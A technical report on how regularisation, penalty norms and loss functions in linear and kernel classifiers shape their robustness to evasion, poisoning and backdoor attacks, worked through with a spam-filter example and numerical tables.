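# How regularisation and the choice of loss affect a classifier's vulnerability to evasion and poisoning

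## Regularised risk minimisation and the two kinds of attack

Regularised empirical risk minimisation is a common way of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. A designer gathers labelled examples, picks a loss function that measures how bad each prediction is, and uses an optimiser to find the weights that minimise the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge classifiers are all trained this way and differ mainly in the loss.

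An attacker can target such a classifier by altering an input after training so that the classifier gets it wrong, which is called evasion, or by tampering with the training examples, which is called poisoning. Spam filters were early targets of both. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date the evasion of linear spam filters to 2004 and the poisoning of spam classifiers to 2008. A spam filter serves as the example in what follows because it is easy to picture.

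### The training objective

Suppose the filter represents each email as a vector x of word counts, with one entry per word. Each email also has a label y, which is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. A linear classifier has a vector w, which contains a weight for every word, and an offset b. It gives each email a score of w·x + b and classifies the email as spam when the score is positive. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

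Take a filter with only two words, a weight of 3 on "prize", a weight of −4 on "meeting" and b = −2. An email that contains "prize" three times and "meeting" once scores 9 − 4 − 2 = 3, so the filter calls it spam. Whether that is right depends on the label, and the margin m = y(w·x + b) captures this. If the email really is spam, m = 3. If it comes from a colleague who is organising the office raffle, m = −3. (Writers on support vector machines often use "margin" for the geometric distance to the boundary, which is the score divided by the length of w. Here it always means the label times the score.)

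Training looks for the w and b that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(mᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of training emails, ℓ is the loss function and mᵢ is the margin of the i-th email. The sum measures how badly the filter fits the examples. The other term is the penalty, and the regularisation parameter λ sets its weight. For the two-word filter ‖w‖² is 9 + 16 = 25, so with λ = 0.01 the penalty comes to 0.125. The optimiser will prefer these weights to weights of zero only if they lower the average loss by more than that.

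Without a penalty, the classifier could give a very large weight to a rare word that happens to occur in two spam emails and no legitimate ones, and that weight would be a poor guide to future mail. The penalty normally excludes the offset b, as in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, part of the manual for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The next section covers how λ moves the boundary.

Software and papers write this trade-off in several ways, which makes values harder to compare. Throughout, λ means the weight in average loss + (λ/2)‖w‖². *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) uses the same form, averaging over clean and poisoned examples together. Support vector machines usually use a parameter C instead. In scikit-learn's *Scaling the regularization parameter for SVCs*, C multiplies the summed loss and the penalty has no adjustable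 weight. Dividing C Σℓ + ½‖w‖² by Cn gives the averaged form with λ = 1/(Cn), so a small C means strong regularisation. For n = 1,000 emails, λ = 0.01 corresponds to C = 0.1, and for 10,000 emails it corresponds to C = 0.01.

Holding C fixed while the training set grows therefore weakens the penalty, even if an attacker causes the growth. For example, adding 100 poisoned emails to a set of 1,000 at C = 0.1 lowers λ from 0.01 to about 0.009. Other conventions need different conversions. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) adds λ‖w‖² to the summed loss, so a value of λ there corresponds to 2λ/n here.

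### The losses

The designer cares about how many emails the filter gets wrong. The 0-1 loss counts these errors directly, since it is 1 when the margin is negative and 0 when it is positive. Loog (2017), in *Supervised Classification*, points out that finding the linear classifier with the lowest 0-1 loss is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for large problems. Designers therefore replace the 0-1 loss with a surrogate, usually a convex one, which makes the objective bowl-shaped, so an optimiser that keeps moving downhill reaches the minimum.

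The table lists the relevant losses and their slopes. The last two columns give the loss and then the slope for the example email, first as spam (m = 3) and then as the raffle organiser's message (m = −3).

| Loss | Formula | Slope in m | At m = 3 | At m = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge (support vector machine) | max(0, 1 − m) | −1 if m < 1; 0 if m > 1 | 0; 0 | 4; −1 |
| Logistic (logistic regression) | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | −1/(1 + e^m) | 0.05; −0.05 | 3.05; −0.95 |
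| Squared (ridge classifier) | (1 − m)² | −2(1 − m) | 4; 4 | 16; −8 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | −e^(−m) | 0.05; −0.05 | 20.09; −20.09 |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, 1 − m)) | −1 if 0 < m < 1; 0 if m < 0 or m > 1 | 0; 0 | 1; 0 |

By the chain rule, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights is the slope of the loss times y times x. At each step of gradient descent, each example therefore shifts the weights in proportion to the slope at that example, while the penalty shrinks them towards zero. A single email has a large effect on the result if the slope there is steep.

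On this measure, the losses differ a great deal for badly misclassified examples. The slope of the hinge loss never exceeds 1 in size, however wrong the prediction, and the logistic slope levels off at the same value. The slope of the squared loss grows in proportion to the error, and that of the exponential loss grows exponentially. The squared loss also has a positive slope at m = 3, so training pulls the score of a correctly classified email back towards 1.

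The ramp loss is a hinge loss with an upper limit. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) builds it by subtracting one hinge from another. In the version in the table, this is max(0, 1 − m) − max(0, −m), and the two slopes cancel for negative margins. The raffle email therefore has a loss of 1 whether its margin is −3 or −300, and a small change in the weights does not affect that loss. However, the ramp loss is not convex, so an optimiser may settle in a local minimum that is not the lowest one. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) accordingly treats bounded losses as more robust to outliers but harder to optimise. Many solvers train ordinary support vector machines through a rewritten version of the problem, called the dual, but according to *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026), the ramp-loss problem has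 no well-established dual formulation.

Constant factors vary between sources too. Loog uses a base-2 logarithm in the logistic loss, so that the loss equals 1 at m = 0 and never falls below the 0-1 loss. With the natural logarithm, the loss at m = 0 is 0.69. The squared loss in scikit-learn has a factor of ½ in front. Such factors only rescale λ, because halving the loss has the same effect on the trained classifier as doubling the penalty.

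### Norms, penalties and kernels

A norm measures the size of a vector. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. An attacker who removes two instances of "prize" from an email and adds one "meeting" changes the word counts by δ = (−2, 1), which has size 3 in ℓ1, about 2.24 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ∞.

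The norm used to limit the attacker affects what an attack looks like. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change, so it allows a large change to a single word, while an ℓ∞ limit allows a small change to every word in the vocabulary at once. For images, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) describes ℓ1 attacks as salt-and-pepper noise on a few pixels, and ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks as a slight blur over all of them.

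When an attacker adds δ to an input, the score of a linear classifier changes by w·δ. The largest change that a δ of size 1 can cause is the dual norm of w. For the weights (3, −4), an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 1 shifts both word counts by 1 in the direction that helps the attack, which changes the score by 3 + 4 = 7, the ℓ1 norm of the weights. With an ℓ1 limit of 1, the best attack shifts only the count of "meeting", by 1, and changes the score by 4, the ℓ∞ norm. With an ℓ2 limit of 1, the best δ points along w and changes the score by 5, the ℓ2 norm. This last attack needs fractional word counts, so it is an idealisation for email. For a limit of ε, each figure is multiplied by ε.

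The same norms also serve as regularisation penalties. The L2 penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖₂², as in the objective above, and the L1 penalty is λ‖w‖₁. The L2 penalty shrinks each weight in proportion to its size, so the shrinkage weakens near zero and the weight rarely reaches it. The L1 penalty pushes each weight towards zero with constant strength λ, however small the weight is, so it drives many weights to exactly zero. The elastic net combines the two penalties.

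Many problems have no good linear boundary. Kernel methods deal with this by applying a linear classifier to transformed inputs φ(x), for instance all products of pairs of word counts. Loog explains that this takes less computation than it might seem to, because the trained score can be written as Σᵢ aᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x) plus an offset, where the xᵢ are the training inputs. The optimiser therefore needs only the inner products k(xᵢ, x) = φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), not the transformed vectors themselves. The Gaussian kernel, k(z, x) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/σ²), corresponds to infinitely many transformed features, and the designer must also choose its width σ. The penalty still acts on the weights in the transformed space, but an attacker changes x in the original space, where the score is no longer linear.

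### Evasion

In evasion, the weights are fixed and the attacker changes an input. Given x with true label y, they look for a change δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the classifier mislabel x + δ. In the running example, a spammer who adds the word "meeting" once lowers the score from 3 to −1, and the email reaches the inbox.

Demontis and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker maximises the loss on the changed input, subject to the limit ε and to lower and upper bounds on each feature. The bounds express practical constraints, such as that a word count cannot go below zero, or that a spammer whose pitch depends on the word "prize" may have to leave that count unchanged. Within these limits, their attacker tries to get the input misclassified as confidently as possible, whereas other attackers look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

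The usual measure is robust error, the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong when an attacker may perturb each one in the worst way within radius ε. When ε = 0, this is the ordinary error rate. Adversarial training builds the worst case into training by replacing each example's loss with the highest loss within the radius. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* formulates it so that it becomes ordinary training when the radius is zero.

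### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoner acts earlier, controlling a fraction τ of the training set. With 100 planted emails among 1,100, τ is about 9%. The calculation is harder than for evasion because the weights are no longer fixed. The attacker has to choose the planted points that will do the most damage after the designer trains on clean and planted points together. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, write this as a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. The inner problem is the training objective, so λ, the penalty and the loss all affect what the attacker can achieve.

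The survey classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attacker wants to reduce overall accuracy, perhaps so that people stop using the filter. A targeted attacker wants errors on particular inputs, such as one advertiser's emails, without other noticeable effects. A backdoor attacker adds training examples that contain a chosen pattern, the trigger, and have a chosen label. If enough spam containing some odd string enters the training set labelled as legitimate, the filter may learn to accept any email with that string while treating other email as before.

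Papers do not always use "targeted" in the same sense. In *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), it covers attacks that push predictions towards a chosen class. Cinà and colleagues treat this property separately from which inputs the attacker wants to affect.

Poisoning attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. Label flipping changes only the emails' labels, as spammers might do by reporting their own messages as "not spam". If an expert checks the labels, the attacker may be limited to making small changes to the emails themselves, which is known as clean-label poisoning. A backdoor attacker must change both the training data and the email they later want to get past the filter, because the trigger has to appear in both. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature with this requirement.

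Both evasion and poisoning attacks also vary in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the loss and λ. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and has to query the classifier and learn from its outputs or practise on a surrogate model. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Much of the research assumes a white-box attacker. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) concede that this assumption is unrealistic in most cases, but they need it to assess the worst case.

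### The designer's choice

Designers usually choose λ without considering any of these attackers. They commonly use cross-validation, which means holding out part of the data, training on the rest with several values of λ, repeating this with other parts held out, and keeping the value that gives the fewest errors on the held-out examples. They often use the penalty and loss that come with the software, or choose ones that train fast or yield probabilities. How does a choice made for accuracy on clean data affect each attack?

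There is no obvious reason why regularisation and the choice of loss should affect vulnerability to every attack in the same way. Vulnerability to evasion depends on how fast the score changes with the input. For indiscriminate poisoning, it depends on how far a few examples can shift the minimum of the training objective, and for a backdoor, on whether the classifier learns a pattern that occurs in only a small part of its training data. The choice of λ may also depend on the attack. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues object that earlier studies of poisoning held λ constant, although a designer who tunes it on poisoned data may well choose a different value.

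## How the penalty and the loss fix the decision boundary

Training sets the weights w and the offset b, which together determine the decision boundary. The direction of w determines which way the boundary faces, and changing b shifts the boundary along that direction. The length of w matters less here, because doubling both w and b doubles every score but leaves the boundary unchanged.

### The weights as a sum of training emails

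At the minimum of the training objective, the gradient is zero. The average loss contributes (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ′(mᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ to the gradient, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss, and the L2 penalty contributes λw. Setting the sum to zero and solving for w gives

w = (1/(λn)) Σᵢ [−ℓ′(mᵢ)] yᵢ xᵢ

The weight vector is therefore a sum of the training emails, each multiplied by its label times the steepness of the loss at its margin, divided by λn. Every solution has to satisfy this stationarity condition, but the condition does not give w directly because the margins depend on w. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) uses the same formula to split a prediction into the contributions of individual training examples.

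With n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, λn is 10. If the loss has a slope of −1 at a spam email, that email adds a tenth of its word counts to w. Such an email containing "prize" three times and "meeting" once adds 0.3 to the weight of "prize" and 0.1 to the weight of "meeting". A legitimate email with the same slope subtracts a tenth of its word counts.

Since the penalty excludes the offset b, the multipliers of the spam emails must add up to the same total as those of the legitimate emails. For a loss that never slopes upwards, such as the hinge, logistic or exponential loss, w therefore points from a weighted average of the legitimate emails to a weighted average of the spam. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, use this property to analyse support vector machines. The loss and λ determine how evenly each average weights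 the emails in its class.

### Which emails count under each loss

The hinge loss gives no weight to an email with a margin above 1. An email with a margin below 1 gets the maximum weight, 1/(λn), which is the C of support vector machines, and one with a margin of exactly 1 can get any weight from 0 to that maximum. The emails with non-zero weight are the support vectors. Deleting any other email, or moving it further to the correct side, leaves the boundary unchanged.

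The logistic loss has no such cut-off. Even at a margin of 10, an email has about 0.005% of the largest possible weight. The loss never reaches zero, so a larger margin always lowers it a little (Rosenberg, 2018, New York University lecture notes).

The exponential loss shrinks in much the same way for correctly classified emails. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) explains its sensitivity to badly misclassified ones by showing that minimising it is the same as minimising the sum of squared standardised residuals of a logistic regression. A standardised residual is the error in the predicted probability divided by its standard deviation. If the model gives an email's true class a probability of 5%, the squared residual is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and at 0.1% it is 999.

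Under the squared loss, the multiplier is 2(1 − m)/(λn), which becomes negative when the margin m exceeds 1. With λn = 10, a spam email at a margin of 3 has a multiplier of −0.4, so training subtracts 0.4 times its word counts from w. An obvious spam email therefore lowers the weights of the words that identify it as spam. A large batch of such emails can move the boundary even though the filter already classifies them all correctly.

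### Weak penalties and the maximum margin

Suppose some linear classifier gets every training email right, so the data are linearly separable. This is common when there are more words than emails. Infinitely many linear classifiers then separate the data, and a very small penalty is enough to determine which one training produces.

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that, as λ goes to zero, the direction of w tends to the maximum-margin direction under the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. Among all w of length 1, this direction makes the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible, so its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training email. In this limit, the choice between these three losses no longer affects the boundary.

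The proof depends on how fast the loss falls. The logistic and exponential losses are positive at every margin, so minimising them makes w grow without limit as the penalty vanishes. Suppose two separating directions of length 1 have smallest margins of 1 and 0.9. When both are multiplied by 100, the exponential loss at the nearest email is e⁻¹⁰⁰ for the first and e⁻⁹⁰ for the second, which is about 22,000 times as large. Even if all 1,000 emails sat at the smallest margin under the first direction, their total loss would be smaller than the loss on the nearest email alone under the second, so the nearest email determines which direction has the lower total loss.

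Formally, Rosset and colleagues require that the loss never increase with the margin, and that the ratio ℓ(t(1 − ε))/ℓ(t) go to infinity for every ε > 0 as t approaches the margin at which the loss vanishes. That margin is 1 for the hinge loss and infinity for the other two. A loss of 1/m fails the second condition because the ratio stays at 1/(1 − ε), so emails far from the boundary keep a share of the weight. The squared loss fails the first because it rises again beyond a margin of 1.

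A support vector machine reaches the limit, the maximum-margin boundary, at a positive λ. Carmichael and Marron show that C > 2/G² is enough, where G is the shortest distance between the convex hulls of the two classes. The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points. In this report's notation, the condition is λ < G²/(2n). With 1,000 emails and G = 2, any λ below 0.002 gives the maximum-margin boundary.

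Logistic regression only approaches the maximum-margin boundary. The same limit appears when a designer leaves out the penalty and trains by gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how the length of w then diverges while its direction converges to the maximum margin. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that gradient descent converges to a direction if and only if the penalised solutions do as the penalty vanishes, and that the two directions are the same. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that this convergence is only logarithmic in the number of steps, so a filter with no penalty that stops training after a reasonable time may still be some way from the limit.

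### Strong penalties and the class means

A large λ keeps w short, which brings the scores of all emails close together. With balanced classes, the margins all end up near zero, where the slope is −1 for the hinge and exponential losses, −½ for the logistic loss and −2 for the squared loss. Under each loss, all emails then have the same multiplier, and the sum in the stationarity condition becomes proportional to the mean of the spam minus the mean of the legitimate mail. This is the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer.

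Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derive the same result from the shape of the loss. When the margin m is near zero, the hinge loss is exactly 1 − m and the logistic loss is approximately 0.69 − m/2, so for a given length of the weight vector w, minimising the average loss maximises the average margin. The boundary then lies as far as possible from the training points on average, whereas with a very weak penalty it lies as far as possible from the nearest points.

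For balanced classes, a support vector machine attains exactly this direction if C is below a threshold that Carmichael and Marron derive. In terms of λ, the condition is λ > D²/4, where D is the largest distance between a spam email and a legitimate one.

When the classes are unbalanced, a strong penalty can misplace the offset. If 60% of the training mail is legitimate and w shrinks towards zero, b alone determines the score, and the filter classifies everything as legitimate. Carmichael and Marron give an example with 20 points in each class. Adding one point to one class made a strongly penalised support vector machine assign every point to that class, although its direction remained close to the difference of the means. Poor accuracy at a very large λ can therefore come from a badly placed offset rather than a bad direction.

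### What the penalty does to a kernel boundary

The stationarity condition also holds for kernel classifiers, with the transformed inputs φ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ. Each training email therefore has the coefficient aᵢ = −ℓ′(mᵢ) yᵢ/(λn) in the score Σᵢ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b. With a Gaussian kernel, each email adds a bump of width σ centred on itself, upwards for spam and downwards for legitimate mail. The height of the bump depends on the slope of the loss at mᵢ.

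When the penalty is strong and the classes are balanced, the bumps all have the same height, and the filter compares an email's average similarity to the spam with its average similarity to the legitimate mail. Carmichael and Marron call this the kernel mean difference. Under a weak penalty, the heights differ and the boundary can bend around individual emails. A Gaussian kernel can separate any training set in which no two inputs are identical, so if the penalty is weak enough, the filter will also fit mislabelled emails.

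With the squared loss and a Gaussian kernel, raising λ removes the fine wiggles in the decision boundary first and its broad shape last. Let K be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. Without an offset, and with a factor of ½ in front of the loss, the coefficients are a = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, a formula that also appears in *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (2026). In the fitted scores, the part of the labels along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ is multiplied by κ/(κ + nλ). If nλ = 10, a part with κ = 1,000 keeps 99% of its size and a part with κ = 1 keeps 9%. For a Gaussian kernel, large eigenvalues usually belong to patterns that vary slowly across the input space and small ones to patterns that vary quickly.

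### A worked example with two features

How much a strong penalty reduces accuracy depends on the variances of the features. If the variance is the same in every direction, a strong penalty may not lower accuracy at all. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) recounts an earlier finding that for two balanced Gaussian clouds, an infinitely strong penalty gave the best accuracy with both the hinge and the squared loss. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) similarly found that simple averaging did better than ridge classification when the variance was not concentrated in a few directions. The result can be very different when the variances are unequal.

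Suppose two balanced classes are normally distributed with means ±μ = ±(1, 0.2). Within each class, the features are independent and have variances of 1 and 0.01. The class means are much closer together on the second feature, but it separates the classes better because its means are four standard deviations apart, compared with two for the first feature. Used alone, the second feature would give an accuracy of 97.7%, and the first would give 84.1%.

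The classifier uses the squared loss with a factor of ½ in front, so that λ enters the result without a factor of its own. (For the loss (1 − m)², every λ below would be twice as large.) Suppose there is enough data for averages to equal their true values. By symmetry, b is zero. Let Σ be the matrix with the two variances on its diagonal. The stationarity condition becomes

(Σ + μμᵀ + λI) w = μ

The term μμᵀw is a multiple of μ, so it changes only the length of w. The direction of w is (Σ + λI)⁻¹μ, which is μ with each entry divided by that feature's variance plus λ.

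| λ | Direction of w | Angle to the difference of the class means | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 20) | 76° | 98.7% |
| 0.1 | (0.91, 1.82) | 52° | 91.5% |
| 1 | (0.50, 0.20) | 10° | 86.0% |
| Very large | (1, 0.2) | 0° | 85.1% |

Dividing each vector by 1 + μ·(Σ + λI)⁻¹μ gives the actual weights, which are (0.17, 3.33) at λ = 0 and (0.40, 0.80) at λ = 0.1.

The second feature is precise but small, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. To produce an average margin of 1 on its own, it would need a weight of 5, which carries a penalty of 12.5λ. The first feature would need a weight of 1, which carries a penalty of 0.5λ. Without a penalty, the classifier relies mostly on the second feature. Even at λ = 0.1, the penalty affects the second feature far more than the first, because λ is ten times the second feature's variance but only a tenth of the first's.

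Without a penalty, the direction is Σ⁻¹μ, known as Fisher's linear discriminant. For normal classes with equal covariances, no other classifier is more accurate, so any penalty in this example lowers accuracy. With real, finite training sets, however, a moderate penalty can raise accuracy by reducing noise in the estimated weights.

### L1 and L2 penalties

The L1 penalty's stationarity condition determines which weights it sets to zero. For feature j, let gⱼ be the average of −ℓ′(mᵢ) yᵢ xᵢⱼ over the training set. Under the L2 penalty, wⱼ = gⱼ/λ, but under the L1 penalty, wⱼ is zero unless |gⱼ| reaches λ. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) extends the decomposition into training examples to penalties such as L1, and the slope of the loss still determines how much each example counts.

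Suppose "winner" occurs twice in an email whenever "prize" occurs once, and together the two words must add 4 to the filter's score. The L2 penalty is smallest with a weight of 0.8 on "prize" and 1.6 on "winner". The L1 penalty is smallest with a weight of 2 on "winner" and zero on "prize". Across a large vocabulary, L2 tends to produce many small weights and L1 a few large ones.

In the two-feature example, the L1 penalty removes the better feature when λ is between about 0.11 and 1, and accuracy falls to the 84.1% that the first feature achieves alone. When λ is 1 or more, both weights are zero. Rosset and colleagues show that, on separable data, as λ approaches zero, the L1 penalty leads to the boundary with the greatest ℓ∞ distance from the nearest training points, whereas the L2 penalty leads to the one with the greatest Euclidean distance.

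### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the angle in the table also measures vulnerability to evasion. If the boundary passes midway between the class means μ₊ and μ₋, each mean lies ½‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ cos θ from it, where θ is the angle between w and μ₊ − μ₋. In the two-feature example, this distance is 0.25 without a penalty and 1.02 in the limit of a strong penalty.

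A boundary can tilt a long way and still classify most ordinary inputs the same way if it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin calculate a case in which the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, so accuracy on clean test data would hardly reveal the tilt.

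They attribute this tilt to overfitting. In one experiment, they trained support vector machines on artificial images whose left half was noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can sort better than chance. A regularised machine was tilted 3° from the difference of the class means and misclassified 2.2% of the training images. A machine without regularisation classified every training image correctly by using accidental patterns in the noise, but it was tilted 87°. Maximising the boundary's distance from the nearest training points had made its average distance from all of them very small.

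They found the same trend on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard set of digit images. As C rose from 0.00001 to 10, the angle grew from about 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at C = 0.01. Up to that value, the boundary tilted mainly along directions in which the images vary a lot, and accuracy improved. Beyond it, the boundary tilted increasingly along directions in which the images vary little, the training error approached zero and the test error rose. In their later work, which covered every pair of digits, strong tilting affected pairs that were hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s, more than easier pairs, such as 0s and 1s.

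The L2 penalty limits the tilt only if distances in the feature space resemble the distances that matter for an attack. When Tanay and Griffin normalised each pixel before training, the angle was about 86° even though they chose C for the best performance. The two-feature example shows why. Dividing the second feature by its within-class standard deviation of 0.1 changes the means to ±(1, 2) and gives both features a variance of 1. Every λ then yields the direction (1, 2), which is (1, 20) in the original units. Scaling by the overall standard deviation, as common software does, lets λ affect the direction somewhat, but even an infinitely strong penalty only brings it to (1, 8).

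The main objection concerns overfitting. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes boundary tilting as an overfitting account, in which better regularisation should fix the problem, and proposes instead that classifiers rely on features that are fragile but help predict the label. The two-feature example fits this description, because the second feature is informative and the classifier with the largest tilt is also the most accurate. Tanay and Griffin allow for this case too, and their MNIST results contain both kinds of tilt. The cause of the tilt matters when choosing λ, because a stronger penalty reduces tilt from overfitting and also improves test accuracy, whereas reducing tilt that comes from a fragile but useful feature lowers accuracy.

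It is less clear whether this account applies to neural networks. Tanay and Griffin suggested that a non-linear form of tilting might explain their vulnerability, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing tilt along low-variance directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list boundary tilting among several competing explanations and see no consensus. They also cite evidence that some adversarial examples lie among realistic images, which tilting along low-variance directions would not explain.

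Direct measurements suggest that a single angle is too simple a description of a network's decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary around each of 100 images, then repeatedly for the nearest one at right angles to all the previous directions. A linear classifier with ten classes could have at most nine such directions, because a change at right angles to all of them would not alter the predicted class. For networks trained on ten classes of small colour images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, and the distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one to the next. They left the connection between this geometry and overfitting to future work.

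## How easily a trained classifier is evaded

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the size of the smallest change that gets an input misclassified. An attacker with a limit of ε can change the score of an input x by at most ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to cancel the whole score, which is possible exactly when ε‖w‖∗ is at least |w·x + b|. The distance from x to the boundary is therefore

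|w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* proves the same condition for classifiers without an offset.

In the two-word spam filter, with weights of 3 on "prize" and −4 on "meeting", the example email has a score of 3. Its distance to the boundary is 3/7 ≈ 0.43 in ℓ∞, 3/5 = 0.6 in ℓ2 and 3/4 = 0.75 in ℓ1. The best ℓ2 attack removes 0.36 of a "prize" and adds 0.48 of a "meeting", while the best ℓ1 attack adds 0.75 of a "meeting" and leaves "prize" alone. A real spammer has to add a full "meeting". Constraints like this can only make evasion harder, so the formula gives a lower bound on the change a real attacker needs. (It also counts changes that turn the email into genuinely legitimate mail, which are of no use to a spammer.)

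If a correctly classified input has a margin m larger than ε‖w‖∗, no attack within radius ε can change its predicted class. The robust error is the share of inputs whose margin is ε‖w‖∗ or less.

### Why smaller weights do not help by themselves

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number multiplies both the score and the dual norm in the denominator by that number, so the distance stays the same. The table shows this for the example email and three versions of the filter that classify every email identically. A penalty therefore doesn't protect a classifier merely by making its weights small.

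| Weights and offset | Margin | ℓ2 distance to the boundary | Gradient of the score | Gradient of the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4), −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| (3, −4), −2 | 3 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.24 |
| (30, −40), −20 | 30 | 0.6 | 50 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

The last two columns give the length of the gradient with respect to the input. For the loss, this is the slope of the loss times the length of w. When the weights are ten times as large, the slope at the email's margin is almost zero, and so is the gradient of the loss. With the hinge loss, the gradient is exactly zero for any margin above 1. An attacker who follows the gradient of the loss may then make no progress, but one who follows the gradient of the score still crosses the boundary after moving 0.6. A small loss gradient is not evidence of robustness by itself, although a later section returns to gradient size to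 compare models.

A penalty can make evasion harder only by moving the boundary, mainly by turning it. Tanay and Griffin explain how this happens by treating the length of w as a scale on the loss. If w is very long, the hinge and logistic losses are close to zero for correctly classified training points and grow in proportion to distance from the boundary for misclassified ones. Training then minimises the total distance of the misclassified points from the boundary, and how close the correctly classified points are has little effect. Raising λ shortens w and shifts training towards maximising the average distance from the boundary, which is the strong-penalty limit described earlier.

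### The two-feature example under attack

In the two-feature example, the classes have means ±(1, 0.2), the features have variances of 1 and 0.01, and the classifier uses the squared loss with an L2 penalty. Let D be the distance from a class mean to the boundary, and S the standard deviation of a class in the direction of the weight vector w. Clean accuracy is Φ(D/S), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An attacker who can move each input by up to ε = 0.3 in ℓ2 distance can move it 0.3 closer to the boundary, so robust accuracy is Φ((D − 0.3)/S).

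| λ | D | S | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 98.7% | 32.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 98.3% | 49.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 91.5% | 76.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 86.0% | 77.5% |
| Very large | 1.02 | 0.98 | 85.1% | 76.8% |

Without a penalty, the class means are only 0.25 from the boundary, so the attacker can flip the classification of more than half of all inputs, even though the classifier is almost perfect on clean data. A penalty of λ = 0.01 raises robust accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points. By λ = 0.1, robust accuracy is within two points of its maximum.

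The maximum is at about λ = 0.3. Beyond that, both clean and robust accuracy fall. The class means move only slightly further from the boundary while the spread of each class along w keeps growing, so more inputs end up near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

The best λ depends on the attacker's strength. At ε = 0.1, a λ of about 0.01 is best, but it improves on no penalty only slightly, from 91.0% to 92.1%. A designer who chose λ = 1 to guard against the stronger attacker would do worse against the weaker one than with no penalty.

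### Matching the penalty to the attack

The loss falls as the margins grow, and the penalty rises with the norm of the weights, so training favours directions with a large ratio of margin to norm. If the penalty uses the dual of the attack's norm, this ratio is the distance to the boundary in the attack's norm. This suggests an L1 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks, which make many tiny changes, an L2 penalty against ℓ2 attacks, and a penalty on the largest weight, λ‖w‖∞, against ℓ1 attacks, which make a few large changes. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* gives the same advice, and the next section derives it from training on perturbed inputs.

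In the two-feature example, each of the three penalties gives a different direction at λ = 0.3. The last three columns of the table give robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 under each kind of attack.

| Penalty | Direction of w | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1, 0) | 84.1% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| L2 | (1, 0.84) | 87.8% | 73.0% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
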